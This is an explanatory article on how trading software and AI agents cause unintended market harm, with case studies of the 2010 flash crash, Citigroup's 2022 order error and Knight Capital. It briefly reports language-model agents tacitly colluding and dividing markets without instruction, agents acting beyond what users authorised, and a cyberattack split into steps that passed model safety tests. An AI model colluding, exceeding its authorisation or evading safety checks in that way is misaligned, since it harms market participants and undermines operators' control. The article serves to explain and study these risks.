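# Unintended consequences of AI agents acting on human instructions: the case of financial trading

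## Orders, trading algorithms and AI agents

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions toward a goal a person has set, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person or firm that gives it orders and is responsible for it. Such agents are new in most lines of work, but people in financial markets have given orders to simpler kinds of software for decades. Much of that software trades with other software that follows its own orders. Occasionally the outcome is one no operator asked for, as on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes.

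### The order book

A trader can sell shares in two basic ways. A market order sells at once at the best price available, so it nearly always goes through, but the price is uncertain. A limit order sells only at a stated price or better, so it may never trade. *Understanding Order Types*, written for investors by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, warns that a market order will not necessarily get the last price shown on the screen and that parts of a large order may trade at different prices.

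Limit orders that find no match on arrival wait in the order book, the list of all open orders. More than half of the world's financial markets use an order book, according to *Limit order books*, a research survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010). The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the difference between them. In the standard arrangement, an incoming market order trades first with the best-priced waiting order and, among orders at the same price, with the one that arrived earliest. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* models this arrangement mathematically.

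Suppose that buyers are bidding for 1,000 shares at $100.00, another 1,000 at $99.90 and another 1,000 at $99.50. Someone sends a market order to sell 2,500 shares. The order works its way down the book:

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares sold | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| $99.90 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $99,900 |
| $99.50 | 1,000 | 500 | $49,750 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,500 | $249,650 |

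The seller gets an average of $99.86 a share, which is $350 less in total than if all 2,500 shares had sold at $100.00. The last price and the bid are now both $99.50, with buy orders for 500 shares left at that price. If the seller had used a limit order at $99.90, 2,000 shares would have sold and the other 500 would have joined the book as an offer to sell at $99.90.

The drop from $100.00 to $99.50 is the order's price impact, the change in price that a given amount of buying or selling causes. The price fell because one seller wanted to sell more shares than the buyers at the highest price had asked for, not because anyone had learned something new about the company. If there had been bids for 3,000 shares at $100.00, the same order would not have moved the price. Traders use the word liquidity for how much one can buy or sell without moving the price far. Gould and colleagues find the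 word hard to define formally and instead use three properties that the economist Albert Kyle proposed in 1985: the cost of buying and quickly selling again, the size of order it takes to move the price by a given amount, and the speed at which the price recovers from a shock that carried no information. A market can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the example, the price's recovery depends on whether new buyers bid at $99.90 and $100.00 in the next few seconds.

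Traders who cannot see the whole book in advance use rules of thumb for impact. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) mentions a common one, the square-root law, which estimates the impact from the spread, the stock's daily volatility, its daily volume and the number of shares traded. Leaving the spread aside, the law is roughly

impact ≈ daily volatility × √(shares in the order ÷ shares traded per day)

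so that an order for 1 per cent of a day's volume, in a stock that typically moves 2 per cent a day, shifts the price by about 0.2 per cent. An order four times as large shifts it by about 0.4 per cent. The rule describes ordinary conditions. It has no term for what other traders will do when they notice the selling.

Many of the orders waiting in the book belong to market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell and who earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Gould and colleagues describe two main risks for market makers. They can end up holding a large stock of something nobody else wants, and they can trade repeatedly with people who know more about its value. They can protect themselves by widening the spread or cancelling their orders, but cancelling takes liquidity away from everyone else when selling is heaviest.

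### Execution algorithms, fast traders and circuit breakers

A seller who knows about price impact will avoid sending 2,500 shares at once. An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market by a fixed rule, such as trading equal amounts every ten minutes or a set share of market volume. This improves the seller's average price only if other traders place new buy orders between the lots. If the algorithm sells the 2,500 shares in five lots of 500 and buyers refill the book after each lot, every share can sell at $100.00. Without new buy orders, the five lots average $99.86, the same as the single order.

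In Britain, the rulebook glossary of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the markets regulator, defines *algorithmic trading* broadly, as any trading in which a computer automatically sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only passes orders on to an exchange.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold only small positions. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the term has no precise legal definition. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* reports that orders in the busiest markets arrive less than a millionth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person watching a screen to take part or intervene. Some fast firms work as market makers, and the FCA counts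 algorithmic trading firms in general as a major source of liquidity across the most actively traded markets. The harm they can do has to be weighed against that service.

When prices move too far too fast, a circuit breaker pauses trading. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the American rules. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, the whole market stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent it closes for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. Each single stock also has a price band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. Trades cannot happen outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The narrowest band is normally 5 per cent either way, so the stock in the example could have fallen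 to about $95 before the band stopped it. A circuit breaker limits a fall and gives people time to think, but it does not prevent the fall from starting or address harm that builds up slowly while prices look normal.

### What a language model adds

An execution algorithm takes numerical instructions, such as to trade 2,500 shares in equal parts over one hour. Most current AI agents are built around a language model, an AI model trained on text that can read news, reason in words and issue commands. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe such an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts using its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as sending an order, and turns the results back into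 text for the next round. That software can also hold an action until a person approves it. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean only that the system produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person, and the word has the same meaning here.

A fund manager could tell such an agent to cut the fund's holding in a company before its results come out, without moving the price much. The agent has to look up the date of the results, decide how much to sell, read press coverage of the company, inspect the order book and choose how fast to sell. It may run an execution algorithm as one of its tools. If a bad news story appears halfway through, it may sell the rest at once. The instruction includes none of these steps and sets no numerical limit on how far the price may move. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, finds the same difference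 between these agents and the older mathematical models of finance, which typically forecast prices or returns. The agents take in text as well as figures, keep a memory of past trades, reason toward a decision and carry it out.

This latitude is the reason to use an AI agent, but it also creates a new way for things to go wrong. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has been asking its member firms about their agents. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists agents that execute trades among the types firms are beginning to explore, and warns that an agent may act beyond what its user authorised or intended. The exposure looks modest for now. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, reports in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

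It is harder to say how this latitude affects a whole market. Breeden worries that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. Reid and colleagues give a reason to expect similar responses. Operators can run many copies of one design, and a flaw in that design then appears in every copy at once, which does not happen in a workforce of separate people. But an agent that can read the news might find that nothing at the company explains a fall in its share price, and hold the shares where a fixed rule would have sold. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

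### Where unintended harm comes from

Sometimes the error is in the order itself. If a manager means to sell 2,500 shares but types 250,000, the program follows the order and sells 250,000, using up every bid in the order book.

In other cases the order is right and the agent is faulty. For example, the manager orders the sale of 2,500 shares. The program sells them, fails to register the exchange's confirmation, and sends the order again.

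An interaction failure can happen without either mistake. Suppose the same order book also has lower bids for 1,000 shares at $99.00 and 1,000 at $98.00. One agent has an order to sell 2,500 shares now. A second, working for a different firm, has an order to sell 1,000 shares if the price falls to $99.60, and a third has an order to sell 1,000 if it falls to $99.20. The first sale takes the price to $99.50. This triggers the second agent, which sells 500 shares at $99.50 and 500 at $99.00. That triggers the third, which sells 500 at $99.00 and 500 at $98.00. The stock has fallen 2 per cent, whereas the original sale alone would have lowered it by half of one per cent. All the orders were reasonable, and all the agents obeyed them. Conditional instructions like these are common, and brokers offer them to the public as stop orders. The SEC warns in its bulletin that a stop order can be filled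 at a price far from the one that triggered it.

Interaction failures include tacit collusion as well as crashes. Software that sets prices can settle into a pattern that keeps profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between the firms. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents did this, and divided up markets between them, without being instructed to.

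The three sources need different remedies. A hard limit, meaning a cap on orders, positions or losses that neither the trader nor the agent can override, would have stopped the 250,000-share order. Better code would have stopped the duplicate. Neither would have prevented the chain of conditional sales, because each sale was small, intended and correct. Real cases are also harder to classify than invented ones. When an agent misreads a vague instruction, one can blame the person's wording or the agent's interpretation. Such disputes are much more common with a language model than with a program that accepts only numbers.

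### What "well designed" means

When discussing interaction failures, an agent counts as well designed if it does what its operator specified and passes its operator's tests. Regulators ask for somewhat more. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) restates the British requirement that firms test whether an algorithm behaves as intended, works under stress, and avoids contributing to disorderly trading. Using that last condition to classify every agent that joins in a crash as badly designed would rule out interaction failures among sound agents by definition. It would also hold firms to a standard they have no sure way of checking.

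It is hard to test whether an algorithm will contribute to disorder, because that depends on what other traders do. A firm can replay an old crisis to see how its algorithm would have traded, but the other orders in the recording do not change in response. In a replay, the second agent's 1,000 shares would never have triggered the third agent. A firm can instead simulate the other traders, but then it has to guess its competitors' private trading rules. The FCA looked at ten trading firms and found that they tested against invented scenarios, historical ones or both. At some firms, the simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought their algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's tests. Academic work on language-model traders has more basic gaps. Of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested an agent's actual trading decisions,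 only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

Safety researchers outside finance have also concluded that a group can fail even when each member works properly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of past disasters to AI, observes that many accidents happen while everything in the system works as intended. Reid and colleagues conclude that such failures do not break down into failures of individual agents, so governing them requires governing the system. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would not spread misinformation on their own but may still pass a false belief along until most of the group holds it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a cyberattack split into steps, each harmless enough in appearance for a model that passed its safety tests to carry out, and concludes that testers must not examine models only in isolation.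 These arguments establish that such failures are possible, but they provide little information about how often they happen, how severe they are, or whether AI agents make them more likely than earlier trading programs did.

Those are questions of fact, and several kinds of evidence bear on them. Official investigators can demand records and question firms, which lets them reconstruct a real crash in detail, but they cannot rerun it with one trader removed. Transaction records show who sold what and when across thousands of accounts, though researchers have to infer why. Economic theory can prove that certain rules together are enough to produce a crash, but not that real traders follow them. Laboratory markets in which learning algorithms or language models trade provide the clearest evidence about causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the trial. However,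 these markets are far smaller and simpler than real ones. Larger simulations restore some of the missing detail but add many more assumptions. Observing agents already at work avoids these artificial conditions, but it has provided the least evidence so far because firms have only begun to let AI agents trade.

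## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, after bad financial and political news from Europe. In the four and a half minutes after 2:41 p.m. New York time, the main indexes fell another 5 to 6 per cent, leaving them 9 to 10 per cent below their opening levels. By about 3 p.m. most prices had largely recovered. No news came out in those minutes that could explain the sudden fall or the recovery.

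Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash and issued preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The final report traces the crash to a very large sell order placed when traders were already nervous. It identifies the seller only as "a large fundamental trader", but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas.

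### An order with no price limit

Waddell & Reed was selling E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index. A futures contract fixes a price today for a trade that settles on a later date. E-minis trade only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000 that week. The seller gains when the index falls, so a fund that owns many shares can sell E-minis to insure against a fall without selling the shares.

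At 2:32 p.m. the company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. This was the largest change in any trader's E-mini position in a single day since the start of the year. The company used an execution algorithm that belonged to the fund's broker, Barclays Capital, according to ai-CIO, a magazine for institutional investors. The algorithm was instructed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", with no minimum price and no minimum period over which to spread the sales.

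Large sellers often tie their sales to trading volume to stay inconspicuous, but the speed of the order then depends on how much other people trade. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report in *The Flash Crash* that about 2.4 million E-minis traded per session on the three days before the crash, or roughly 5,900 a minute. The table applies the fund's instruction to that rate and to two much higher ones.

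| Contracts traded in the previous minute | Contracts the algorithm sells | Time to sell 75,000 at this pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5,900 (average, 3–5 May) | about 530 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 50,000 | 4,500 | 17 minutes |
| 150,000 | 13,500 | 6 minutes |

The real order took about 20 minutes. Nobody had mistyped it, and it would have been a good deal gentler on an ordinary afternoon.

The same company had carried out a sell order of similar size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, so the company already knew of a slower method. But comparing the two orders does not isolate the effect of the settings, because the market on 6 May was also more volatile and had fewer orders waiting in the book.

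### How the selling sped up

The first buyers of the fund's contracts were high-frequency traders, other short-term intermediaries, some long-term investors and arbitrageurs. An arbitrageur buys E-minis when they are slightly cheap and immediately sells the same exposure elsewhere, for example through SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. These trades link the two prices and carry selling pressure from the Chicago futures market into the share market.

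The high-frequency traders wanted to keep their positions small, so they soon began to sell what they had bought. Few long-term investors wanted to buy then, and the traders sold many of the contracts to other high-frequency traders, who also wanted to resell them.

Each resale added to volume. If the algorithm sells one contract to firm A, which sells it to firm B, which sells it to firm C, the exchange records three contracts traded, although only one has left the fund and no long-term investor has yet taken it. The algorithm's formula counted all three. If such resales lift volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 150,000, the algorithm's sales in the next minute rise from 4,500 to 13,500, even though there are no more long-term buyers than before. The formula in effect treated volume as a measure of liquidity, and the official report warns that volume is not a reliable measure of liquidity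 in a volatile market.

In the last seconds before futures trading paused, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The official report calls this a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28 p.m. the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

It is uncertain how much of the fall this loop explains. At a 9 per cent target, the algorithm's sales can grow through resales alone only if each contract it sells leads to more than eleven contracts of trading within the minute, because 9 per cent of eleven is about one. With fewer resales, its sales shrink again unless other people's trading raises the volume. The seconds of hot-potato trading suggest that resales could run very high for a short time, but not that they stayed that high for the whole thirteen minutes from the start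 of the order.

### Single shares, the pause and the recovery

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME called Stop Logic stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of stop orders is about to push the price more than 6 index points beyond its last level. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The market then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied at once and soon began to climb.

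The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Under the same instruction, it sold the other 40,000 or so while the price was recovering. This is hard to explain if the order's size alone pushed the price down. It suggests that the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much.

The worst price swings in individual shares came next, as falling prices triggered many small investors' stop orders when there were hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) repeats two of the best-known cases. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Such prices came from stub quotes, which are placeholder orders that traders had entered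 at absurd prices and never expected to be filled. Once every serious order was gone from the book, the next sell order matched a placeholder. By 3:08 most securities were back near their earlier prices. The price bands that now cover individual shares were introduced later.

Regulators largely credited the pause with the recovery, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation. Public reports of SPY trades began to arrive late just as the crash started, and the delay kept growing. When it reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices on their screens made no sense, then returned once the labels showed that the reports were late. The delay could equally have been a side effect of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their idea preliminary and tenuous, and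 the pause and the labelling happened too close together to tell from their timing which one led to the recovery.

### What the transaction records show

The official report describes what large groups of traders did. Kirilenko and colleagues had records that let them check this account by account. Their data cover every E-mini trade in the main session from 3 to 6 May 2010. For each trade, they give the price, the quantity, the time to the second, codes for the buying and selling accounts, and which side traded against a waiting order. The data omit orders that never traded, so they cannot show who cancelled orders.

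Kirilenko and colleagues classified more than 15,000 accounts by their trading behaviour because this market has no official label for high-frequency traders. They counted an account as a short-term intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and it stayed close to that position throughout the day. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders.

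| Class | Rule | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume on 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 most active intermediaries | 16 | 28.6% |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries | 179 | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of own volume | 1,263 | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of own volume | 1,276 | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else with 10 contracts or more | 5,808 | 40.1% |
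| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 | 0.3% |

The first two classes are based on behaviour before 6 May. A firm that normally held small positions but built up a huge one during the crash would therefore have stayed in its class, and the change would have been visible.

No such change appeared. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. From 2:32 to the pause, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb only a fraction of that difference. Opportunistic traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the rest.

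Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. Outside the crash, high-frequency traders bought about 31 more contracts for each tick the price rose in the same second, and sold as many for each tick it fell. A tick is the smallest possible price move, a quarter of an index point. Market makers did the reverse, selling about 15 contracts for each tick up. As prices collapsed, the figure for high-frequency traders changed by only about one contract, well within statistical error. The figure for market makers dropped from 15 to about one, which means that they had almost stopped trading against same-second price moves.

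The high-frequency traders thus sold as the price fell, both on quiet days and on 6 May. This was partly because they were quick to trade against other people's orders just before those orders went out of date. On the three earlier days, they did 34 per cent of the selling that hit waiting buy orders at the best price, but 55 per cent of it in the last 100 contracts before that price dropped. On a quiet day, they soon reverse their small positions and the effect passes. On 6 May, shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the crash, and the price fell much further as they did so.

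This evidence favours an interaction failure over a malfunction. A broken program should trade differently from the day before, but the fastest firms, which were the most obvious ones to suspect, did not. The fund's algorithm kept to its volume target. Market makers did change their trading, but as one would expect of traders who have taken on as much risk as they can bear. The intermediaries followed their usual rules in response to something new, a one-sided flow of orders much larger than their usual holdings.

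The margin of error on that one-contract shift was about 14 contracts either way, so the test rules out a reversal of the pattern but not a moderate change. There are signs of such a change during the recovery, when high-frequency traders sold slightly as prices rose. The study also does not independently confirm the official report, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the report drew on an early version of their paper.

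The order itself is also open to question. The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* collected views from the industry soon after the report. A research director at the broker Instinet called a price limit an important layer of protection. The magazine noted that the fund and its broker would normally both have had staff watching such an order, and asked why nobody stepped in. If a $4 billion order with no price floor was careless on such a day, part of the crash can be put down to human error. But the order did its damage through the responses of other traders. At the previous days' pace of trading, it would have taken more than two hours to execute.

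### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) responded to the official report the next day. It defended the order as a legitimate hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio and said the fund had entered it in small pieces. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. The fund made less than 5 per cent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* carried a similar argument from Waddell & Reed, which believed that about 250 firms had been trading E-minis during the sell-off and that the market would normally absorb an order of this size easily.

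Most of these figures fit the official report, which also puts more than half of the fund's sales after the low. Even the 5 per cent share is roughly what the volume rule would produce, because the algorithm sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If volume jumps from 50,000 contracts in one minute to 150,000 in the next, the algorithm sells 4,500 in the second minute, or 3 per cent of that minute's trading. Its share returns to 9 per cent once volume stops rising. A low share at the steepest point is therefore not evidence that the loop was absent.

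The weak point of CME's argument is that it compares the order with total volume, which on 6 May included the same contracts passing repeatedly between fast traders. The gap between long-term selling and long-term buying is a better measure of pressure on the price. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, slightly more than the whole gap of 33,944. If everyone else had traded exactly as they did, long-term buying and selling would have almost balanced without the fund. CME also had a stake in the matter, since the crash began on its exchange.

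Nanex, which sells market data, went further and cleared the fund altogether. ai-CIO reported that Waddell & Reed had given Nanex the fund's trading records, which Barclays certified. Nanex concluded from these records that most of the fund's selling came after the crash. The fund's trades were "practically absent during the torrential sell-off", it said in Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, told The TRADE that the algorithm did take price into account. He blamed high-frequency firms, which in his view had dumped their contracts as fast as they could at any price.

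The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who also worked with records from the fund, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. This contradicts Nanex's claim that the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers. Even if the fund had only waited, each buyer would still have been left with a contract to resell. Nanex and Kirilenko and colleagues differ less than they seem to about the fast traders. Both describe firms that sold aggressively to cut their positions as prices fell. Nanex calls that selling the cause of the crash, while Kirilenko and colleagues show that the same firms traded in much the same way on days when nothing went wrong.

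In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders without intending them to be filled, to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the complaint, Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices a little above the market, 2,400 contracts in all. Other traders would see the large supply and lower their own prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders moved the price on 6 May.

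Aldrich and colleagues tested this with data on the whole visible order book, including orders that never traded. In the hour before the crash, sellers were offering far more contracts than buyers were bidding for, at price levels that fit the allegations. The researchers then used 34 days of data from 2010 and 2011 to measure how such an imbalance affects the price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts offered for sale at those levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent. The price fell about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. Similar imbalances had also appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

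That makes Sarao an unlikely main cause, but it does not fully clear him. The estimate is an average over mostly calm days, and a large volume of sell orders may have more effect on traders who are already close to leaving the market. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some algorithms might have stopped trading because of what they saw at those deeper price levels, and that nobody can now disprove this. They conclude, much as the regulators did, that the unsettled market and the size and execution of the fund's order are together enough to explain the crash.

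Menkveld and Yueshen look instead at the links between markets. The same exposure to US shares trades in Chicago as the E-mini and on several stock exchanges as SPY. While arbitrageurs connect these markets, a large seller in one can reach buyers in all of them. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, explains that when arbitrage weakens, the seller reaches only local buyers, and the price has to fall further to attract enough of them. The evidence is that prices of the S&P 500 products, and of the 31 shares that crashed hardest, moved unusually far apart across exchanges seconds before they plunged. The shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of Yueshen's business school.

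Menkveld and Yueshen, whose paper is also titled *The Flash Crash*, put the breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause and some three minutes after the steep fall had begun. The breakdown could therefore have made the last minute much worse, but it could not have started the decline. They call their evidence "suggestive".

Data from Aldrich and colleagues suggest why the arbitrage failed. Until the pause, SPY orders on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to price changes in Chicago within about eight thousandths of a second, so the connection was working. After the pause, the response vanished for roughly eight minutes, and for about three of them SPY cost up to five index points more than the E-mini. Any arbitrageur able to trade could have profited from that gap, but Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that many could not trade. They had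 been buying E-minis and selling SPY as prices fell, and had reached the position limits set in advance by their clearing firms, which guarantee their trades. If so, limits that each protected one firm together removed the traders who would have brought the two prices back into line.

### What one crash can prove

The accounts are more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests. A crash can need several conditions at once: a nervous market, a huge order with no price limit, fast traders with little room to hold contracts, and weakening arbitrage. If removing any one of them would have prevented the crash, each was a cause, and no calculation can divide the blame among them. The fund's order may therefore have been a cause despite its small share of trading volume, and others may share responsibility even if the crash could not have happened without that order.

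Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers have never seen the code of the algorithms that were trading, so they cannot work out what each would have done if one condition had been missing. The closest substitute is to look at other days that shared some of the conditions. On 9 August 2011, CME handled more messages than on any previous day, in a similarly tense market, and the E-mini followed a similar path for most of the same afternoon hour but did not crash. It also did not crash on the days with lopsided order books, or when the fund sold 75,000 contracts over five hours. These comparisons show that heavy message traffic, a large excess of sell orders or a very large sale is not enough by itself to cause a crash, but they cannot show which combination would be.

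The market lost 5 per cent in minutes even though the order was legitimate, the algorithm kept to its setting, fast traders behaved as usual and the safeguard worked. One such case is not enough to estimate how often to expect another, and later flash crashes help little because they did not all begin in the same way. The 2010 crash began after a fund set out to sell 75,000 contracts, whereas in 2013 prices plunged after hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House.

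## When the human order is the fault

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. This was clearly a mistake, whereas people still argue over whether the 2010 sell order was careless. Two British regulators reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The notices describe the typing error and the screens, warnings and staffing that failed to stop it.

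### From $58 million to $444 billion

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. The trader wanted to offset part of that risk by selling European shares on a public holiday in Britain. A spreadsheet tool that calculated how much of each stock to sell was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly.

That system had two fields for the size of a basket, a group of shares traded together. One took a dollar value and the other took a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created orders in 349 stocks totaling $444 billion.

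A check figure on the screen should have revealed the error. The system normally calculated it by multiplying the number of units by the index's last closing price. That morning the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price, which gave −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million, took the figure as confirmation, and did not look at the other fields, which showed the true total.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, Citigroup's name for hard limits. The others came from soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and contained no figure, because the system had no price data to calculate the total. Without scrolling down, the trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all".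 A final box then gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
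| Suspended once trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The table shows why the regulators give different figures for what reached the algorithm. The PRA uses $196 billion, the value of the orders that left the order system. The FCA's public statement uses $189 billion, the value remaining after the execution system refused $7 billion of those orders.

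The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket by value. They cancelled any order in a single stock worth over $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. But the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The basket the trader intended would have averaged about $170,000 a stock, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the $2 billion limit.

The algorithm worked as designed, spreading each order over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading volume. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The regulators write only that the fall coincided with the sales, not how much of it came from other traders' reactions.

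At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected a $1.075 billion position that would gain if shares rose. Instead, the screen showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, and it was growing quickly. The trader found the error in the order and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold 0.3 per cent of the basket, and the mistake cost it $48 million.

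### Why two monitoring teams missed it

Citigroup had a team that monitored the execution of the bank's own orders to catch such errors. Because of scheduled leave that day, the team handed over at 8:48 to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Eight minutes later, that desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million and all visibly linked to a single trader. The desk did not pass them on. Its staff were busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and were phoning other trading desks and reading the newswires to find out. The FCA also says the monitoring operation was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year.

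Another team monitored all of the firm's markets for disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and these accounted for most of the value involved. The team emailed the client desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

None of these alerts could stop an order unless somebody read the alert and acted. The execution system's automatic controls did better, suspending 242 orders. One of them stopped trading in a stock once its price had moved 15 per cent from its level when the order began. The system would have suspended more orders under the earlier threshold of 5 per cent, which Citigroup raised in March 2020 during the turbulence at the start of the pandemic. Citigroup did not review the new threshold until after the accident.

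### Knight Capital: correct orders, faulty software

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost almost ten times as much on 1 August 2012, although its customers' orders were correct. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update.

Knight's router took in customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. When orders carrying the marker arrived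 on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders long after it had filled the original ones.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost over $460 million on them. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

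People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and a Power Peg error, but staff did not generally read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Technicians then tried to fix the problem while the market was open by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

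The SEC points to the lack of a check comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. It also found that a second technician's review of the installation could have caught the server that had been missed. A cap on the size of customers' orders would not have helped, because the orders were small.

### How an order goes wrong

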